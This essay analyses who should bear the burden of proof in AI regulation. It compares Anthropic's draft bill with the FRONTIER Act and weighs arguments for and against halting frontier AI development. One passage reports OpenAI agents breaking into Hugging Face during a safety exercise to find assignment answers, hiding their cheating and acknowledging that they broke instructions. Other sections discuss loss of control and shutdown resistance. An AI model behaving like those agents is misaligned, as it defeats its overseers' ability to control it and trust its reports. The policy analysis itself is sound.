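When neither side can persuade the other, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. A law on AI could likewise require developers to show that a model is safe, or it could let them release the model unless the state shows that it is dangerous.

Suppose regulators examine 100 models. The evidence shows that 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous, but leaves the other 60 in doubt, and 5 of those 60 are in fact dangerous. If developers must prove safety, regulators block 70 models, including 55 safe ones. If the state must prove danger, regulators block 10 and let 5 dangerous ones through.

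A drug company can meet its burden of proof with a trial that compares patients who take the medicine with patients who don't. AI developers have no equally reliable way to rule out a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework on related grounds, saying that its outside audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that don't yet exist. Until they do, a strict duty to prove safety could amount to a ban.

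A state that has to prove a company's activity is dangerous depends on evidence the company holds. A law can reduce this difficulty by requiring the company to supply that evidence while the state still has to prove its case.

Compulsory testing does part of this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to an Energy Department programme before release. This resembles the testing of medicines, though submitting a model for tests is a lighter burden than proving it safe.

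The burden of proof could also depend on the decision. Publishing model weights is irreversible, so there is a good case for making the company justify it. If a government wants to withdraw a model that hospitals already rely on, it should have to show why, because withdrawal could harm patients immediately.

### Two bills in Congress

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that put the burden of proof for blocking a model on the government. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to meet the casualty and damage thresholds in California's law and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

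The main AI safety bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft, but lets the Commerce Secretary act before going to court.

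| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can block a model?** | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary |
| **When does the block start?** | When the court orders it | When the company receives the order |
| **Who has to justify it?** | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary, at a hearing after the first order |
| **How closely does a court check?** | It decides every question "without deference" to the department or evaluators | It can overturn a final order only if the order is unreasonable or unlawful |
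| **Who can evaluate models?** | Organisations that register and certify themselves | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. After receiving the order, the company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary also makes the first ruling on the order, and must do so within 30 days of the request.

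A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order only by making a new finding. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If a mistaken provisional order lapses without being replaced, a judge might never review it.

The act also weakens the imminence condition, which caused much trouble in the debate about first strikes. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the harm could be years away. A model that already exists and could foreseeably cause a disaster in 2030 might qualify today. A court could read the words more narrowly, but the Secretary would make the first decision.

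Whether the government should act before a court decides depends on what could happen in the meantime. Suppose a court needs ten days, and suspending the model during those days costs $2 billion. If a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe in that time, immediate suspension is worthwhile when the model is more than 20% likely to be dangerous. If the company is about to publish the weights, and publishing a dangerous model's weights would have a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the threshold falls to 0.4%.

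### The critics and the company's answer

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Before blocking a model, a court would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but is more likely to overlook it if the law lists only the harms of blocking a model.

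The draft also does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticism in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft bill didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but thought the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Cimino agreed that "the bar can't be so high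 that the power never gets used" and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for casualties and damage.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are a poor comparison because a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He thinks the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also notes that the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. A similar procedure for AI could remove most of the delay while keeping the decision with a judge.

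The two bills would also leave fewer bodies outside the federal government to judge the evidence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could still choose to receive reports and enforce the federal rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

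Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the company would revise its wording on state law and make clearer that states should have a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Anthropic's fear of abuse has some basis in its experience with Fable 5. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who criticized the company's regulatory strategy but also opposed the government's action. They warned that unexplained export controls would make companies delay new models. But Cimino said Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls, so the government might still be able to use them without first going to court.

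The FRONTIER Act would forbid every federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's own procedure. This would protect more strongly against improvised orders, though a government could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

### What each judge stands to gain

Governments want protection from AI disasters, but they also want economic growth and better weapons. A minister might use safety as a pretext to act against a critic, and might also overlook a danger in a model that the army uses. A court has less to gain from doing either, but it depends on experts to explain the evidence, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to.

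Safety organisations don't profit from selling models, but they can attract donations and influence when people fear AI. Someone who has spent years warning of a disaster may also find it hard to accept that it is unlikely. These interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check. Readers can check Calvin's criticism of the instructions to the court without trusting Encode, because anyone can read the draft.

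Rival states have even stronger reasons to mislead. A country that is behind in AI would benefit if the leader stopped, while the leader would benefit if everyone believed that only its rivals' projects were dangerous. Countries without frontier developers may be more neutral about the race, though they may fear losing access to the technology. A review panel with members from all three groups would still have biased members, but they would be less likely to all favour the same answer.

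Evaluators have interests too. Anthropic's draft allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator can still hope that a favourable report will bring more work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would check evaluators' independence from the industry before licensing them. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

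This licensing rule applies only part of Buchanan and Keohane's idea, because it penalises evaluators who miss a danger but not those who raise an honest false alarm. A developer that hires its own evaluator can punish false alarms by switching to another evaluator, but it can punish accurate warnings the same way. The government could remove that pressure by charging all developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

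A fuller version of the scheme would require both the Commerce Secretary and the developer to make specific claims before a suspension, about matters such as whether a model can defeat a particular safeguard. Independent reviewers could test the model in isolation during the suspension. The government would use money it had set aside to compensate the developer if the Secretary's claims proved false, and the developer would pay a penalty if its own claims proved false.

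A decision to suspend an AI model would be easier to review than a preventive war in one respect, because the model remains available for testing, whereas a war may destroy the evidence. Reviewers could establish what the model can do, but not whether it would have caused a catastrophe. No one could collect a penalty after human extinction, so penalties would have to apply to earlier failures, such as concealing a dangerous test result.

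## Arguing both sides of a halt to frontier AI development

People who want to stop frontier AI development altogether think AI's failures so far are warning enough. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put that demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already gone further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

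Supporters of a halt argue that companies will soon build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. They say nobody knows how to keep such AI under control, and that it may well kill everyone if it escapes control. Extinction would be permanent, they argue, whereas a halt would only delay development. Opponents dispute each of these claims and argue that a halt would itself do serious harm.

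### Two versions of a halt

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people use the word for AI far beyond human ability, so a ban that applies once AI merely matches people would take effect earlier than the bill's title suggests.

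The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Abroad, the United States would rely on treaties, allies and export controls. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs".

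The bill's widest provision bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed characteristics include the ability to deceive humans and the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

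Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that halts frontier AI development everywhere, with no fixed end date. Governments would gather the most powerful AI chips in places that inspectors can monitor. They suggest that nobody be allowed more than about eight of the best 2024 chips outside those places. The treaty would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods. If a country stayed out and built a large data centre anyway, the others would have to be ready to destroy it. A reader can accept the rest of the treaty and still reject bombing data centres, which requires much stronger evidence, enough to justify a war.

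### How fast AI is improving

Supporters of a halt can point to rapid progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent Space. Epoch revised the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain most of such a large gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar games.

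AI may also be speeding up its own development. In November METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The estimated rate is close to the doubling used as a trigger in Anthropic's scaling policy, although that trigger is based on overall capabilities and an earlier comparison period. If the acceleration continues, legislators have less time than the pace of the last few years would suggest.

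Opponents can reply that these tasks are the easiest for AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch therefore gave models some of its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the two best models averaged 65% when Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to people.

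Epoch tested six models in November, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. Progress is also uneven in other ways. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for an earlier model. But Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds that the model trailed an Anthropic model at programming.

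Epoch's results also support the case for a halt. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, while its predecessor averaged 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, the newer model closed about half the gap between its predecessor's score and 100%. An opponent of a halt who relies on the November result should therefore say what they would conclude if a model met the employee standard next spring.

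Whether an AI can do an employee's work is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A model can check whether it has broken into a computer, so hacking is easy to grade and practise. A system that cannot plan a good research project might still be very good at hacking. But building superintelligence probably does require good research, and the Epoch tests are the best evidence that AI still needs people for that.

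### Whether anyone could control it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers train an AI system rather than writing its goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligent system might likewise pursue goals that no one chose, use up resources people need to live, and stop anyone who tried to switch it off.

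The best recent evidence for part of this is the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

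OpenAI's training evidently did not stop its agents from breaking rules they could describe. This is a serious failure but weak evidence for the book's larger theory. The agents cheated to complete work people had given them, much as a student might steal an exam paper to pass. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, likewise rejects the usual description of such systems as rogue while accepting that they pose risks. Supporters can reply that the motive hardly matters, because a system that breaks into a company to finish a task might also resist shutdown to finish it.

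Opponents of a halt expect people to learn from the many possible disasters that are worse than a break-in but short of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that small failures cannot prepare anyone for a system strong enough to defeat humanity, because no one would survive the first failure with that system. Their worry is coherent, but it makes the theory very hard to test beforehand.

The argument still has at least three steps: companies build such AI, they lose control of it, and the loss of control kills everyone. For the chance of extinction to be 95%, each step would have to be about 98% likely given the ones before it. For a chance of 10%, each would have to be about 46% likely. But the halt in the earlier example was worthwhile if the chance of extinction was above 2%, which requires each step to be only about 27% likely. Refuting the near-certainty in the book's title therefore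 leaves much of the case for a halt intact. A critic would have to show that at least one step is quite unlikely, or that a halt would cost more or achieve less than in that example.

### What the insiders' warnings are worth

Some of the people building frontier AI systems are frightened of them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

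Others have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". All four are worried, but their statements are compatible with very different probabilities of catastrophe.

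None of these estimates is a measurement, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. The number of insiders who speak out is also weak evidence of what their colleagues believe. Suppose AI companies employ 10,000 technical staff, and 2% of them expect a catastrophe. Those 200 people might resign or sign a statement, while the other 9,800 have no reason to announce that they don't expect one. An anonymous survey of all the staff would be better evidence than any list of names.

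Insiders are much more credible on narrower questions. If the people whose job is to make AI safe say they have no reliable method for the next generation of models, outsiders should take that seriously. Their testimony is much stronger evidence for the premise that control is unsolved than for a predicted date for the end of the world.

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that waves of alarm about AI have come at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter asked companies to pause large AI experiments. The earlier warnings would be evidence against the new ones if they had predicted disasters that failed to happen, but a warning that something might happen within ten years has not been proved wrong after three. Coxon's warning is even harder to test, because Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone, and reaching 2030 without a disaster would not contradict that.

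### What a delay costs

Supporters of a halt argue that society can make up for a delay but cannot undo extinction. This is true for the human species but less true for individuals, because someone who dies of cancer during a halt cannot benefit from a cure discovered afterward.

Suppose that AI, without a halt, would soon prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that a five-year halt would delay this by five years. The halt would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Since about 8.2 billion people are alive, the expected number of lives saved by the halt would exceed this loss if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, this threshold rises to about 1.8 points. Counting years of life instead of lives would probably lower both thresholds, because many of the people who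 die each year are old.

These reductions are small compared with Hubinger's 10%, even though the calculation ignores future generations and uses optimistic assumptions about what AI can do for medicine. But the halt is justified only if it lowers the risk. If researchers are no better at controlling AI after five years, 30 million people will have died because of the delay and extinction will be as likely as before. One of the most important questions in the dispute is therefore how much safety research can achieve without new frontier models to study.

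A lasting ban does worse in this calculation because the loss grows every year, reaching 600 million lives after a century at six million a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, also treats the two measures differently in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban that only Congress could lift.

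Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre that would let companies keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more powerful systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they had sufficient control over them. Unlike a permanent ban, this gives companies a reason to solve the problem of controlling these systems. But if nobody finds a way to provide that assurance, the halt on more powerful systems would also be permanent.

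### Slow institutions and fast machines

Some opponents of the superintelligence story still think AI will transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly this happens. For example, a hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to train its doctors, settle who is liable for mistakes and win patients' trust.

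If AI's effects arrive slowly, society has time to respond to the bad ones. Kapoor and his co-authors want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. Examples would be secure software and early detection of new diseases. Such defences have an advantage over a halt because they also protect people against a model that a foreign company has built, or one whose weights are already public.

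The argument develops Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explain that a "normal" technology can still be as important as electricity, and object to treating AI as a separate species. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are harsher in *AI as Social Technology*, also published by the Institute, calling it a scandal that a science-fiction dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate. But the dream's origin doesn't make it false, since science fiction writers also imagined space travel before it was achieved.

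One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that people like the 2025 essay mainly because they want it to be true, which may be so but doesn't count against the essay's argument. A better objection is that the bottlenecks are weakest where supporters of a halt see the most danger. AI companies can adopt their own tools quickly, as METR's estimate suggests. And AI that acts without permission can affect organizations that haven't adopted it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

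The slowness of institutions can even be an argument for a halt. If hospitals take years to adopt a useful AI system, they will probably also take years to adopt defences against a dangerous one, and a halt would give them time to catch up. An opponent can answer that organisations rarely prepare for a threat they have not met, and so might waste the time. Software companies provide evidence for both views, since many do fix security flaws, but only after an attack.

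### Who gains power from a halt

A government that can decide who builds AI has great power over everyone who wants to build it. If the bill's ban on precursor characteristics spared existing strong models, the companies that had them might keep their lead because competitors could not catch up. Otherwise, prosecutors could threaten almost any leading company. Reason notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a company could commit a crime without meaning to break the law. Marcus adds that measuring AI's abilities is so complicated that an authoritarian government could manipulate the rules.

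Supporters answer that a race would concentrate power even more. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If Trump is right, winning would give one company or government far more power than any regulator has, and no court could take it back. This argument holds only if superintelligence is near and one side can keep it to itself. If several companies keep producing similar models, the regulator poses the greater risk of concentrated power.

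Marcus also thinks a unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Many company leaders share the concern about acting alone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on another bill, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition.

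Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make a system safe. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023 but has since withdrawn it. Supporters of a halt regard this as a reason for a law. Casar said that letting companies decide how much risk to take "is not how this works in any other industry". A law can bind every company in the country, but it cannot bind China, and the value of an American halt depends heavily on how much work moves abroad. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group whose chief executive wants an enforceable agreement with China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban.

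### Facts, values and the burden of error

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but others would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon do research as well as leading scientists? | Fact | Testing each new model on real research work |
| Can developers keep such AI under control? | Fact | Experiments and incident records, though only for systems that exist |
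| Would a halt make later AI safer? | Fact | Checking whether safety methods developed on old models work on new ones |
| May a government let some patients die to lower a risk to everyone? | Value | Public debate and elections |
| How much do the lives of future people count? | Value | Philosophical argument, which has not settled it so far |
| What should a government do while the facts are in doubt? | Burden of error | A rule that legislators choose beforehand |

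The last question is whether a government should risk halting development unnecessarily or letting it continue when it should have been halted, if it cannot rule out either mistake. Two ministers could agree on the numbers and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose both believe that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5% and 5%, and that a halt is worthwhile above 2%. One would halt development unless someone shows that the chance is below 2%, while the other would let it continue unless someone shows that the chance is above 2%.

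Sanders told an interviewer that he would "rather be called an alarmist than somebody who fell asleep at the switch", according to Narativ. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, whom Marcus quotes, thinks that people should at some point "ban banning things based on hypothetical risks" and deal with the actual ones. Both warn against real mistakes. But while being called an alarmist would harm Sanders, an unnecessary halt would mostly harm patients, workers and investors. Rasmussen's rule would prevent bans aimed at any harm that has not yet happened, including harms that nobody could survive.

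### Where each side reasons as governments did in 2002

The bill's provision on precursor characteristics repeats the mistake analysts made with Iraq's aluminium tubes, which they judged by what Iraq could use them for. It would ban a system for having a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, although many harmless systems may have the same trait. For example, an assistant that helps engineers write code faster can speed up AI research without being a step towards extinction.

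Sanders's office also failed to mention in its press release that the OpenAI agents it described breaking out were in a safety exercise and were looking for answers to an assignment. The office quoted three alarming messages from among tens of thousands. It also argued that because AI has helped create new viruses, it could help create weapons that kill tens of millions. But making, testing and spreading such a weapon are separate steps, each with its own probability. Sanders says he would rather be an alarmist, which is much the same appeal Condoleezza Rice made when she warned of a mushroom cloud.

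The differences are just as important. Curveball's handlers kept him away from American interrogators, whereas Coxon, Hubinger and Scholz spoke under their own names and reporters can question them. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, even though doing so was embarrassing. Above all, a halt to AI development at home would not kill innocent foreigners, and Congress could end it if the evidence changed. The book's plan to destroy data centres in countries that refuse to join has neither of these advantages. It comes closest to the reasoning of 2002, because governments would risk starting a war over what a machine might do later.

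Opponents of a halt sometimes also argue from a harm that has not yet occurred. One popular objection is that China might build superintelligence first, so the United States must hurry. Like the case for invading Iraq, this argument justifies accepting a grave danger now because a rival might acquire a terrible weapon at some unknown date. Anyone who demands strong evidence before a halt should demand it for this claim too, including evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence and could succeed.

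People who dismiss every warning because earlier alarms came to nothing are overcorrecting, as American agencies did after underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. A false alarm in 2023 would be a reason to check the next warning carefully, but it would be very weak evidence about a model built later.

Kapoor and his co-authors are an exception, because they take the possibility of AI improving itself seriously, want more evidence about it, and propose defences that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. Their position is closer to that of people who wanted UN inspectors to continue their work in Iraq in March 2003. They could oppose the invasion with some confidence because the inspectors were already there and finding answers. An opponent of a halt who supports compulsory testing can make a similar argument. One who also opposes testing is asking the public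 to do without both the halt and the tests that could show whether it is needed.
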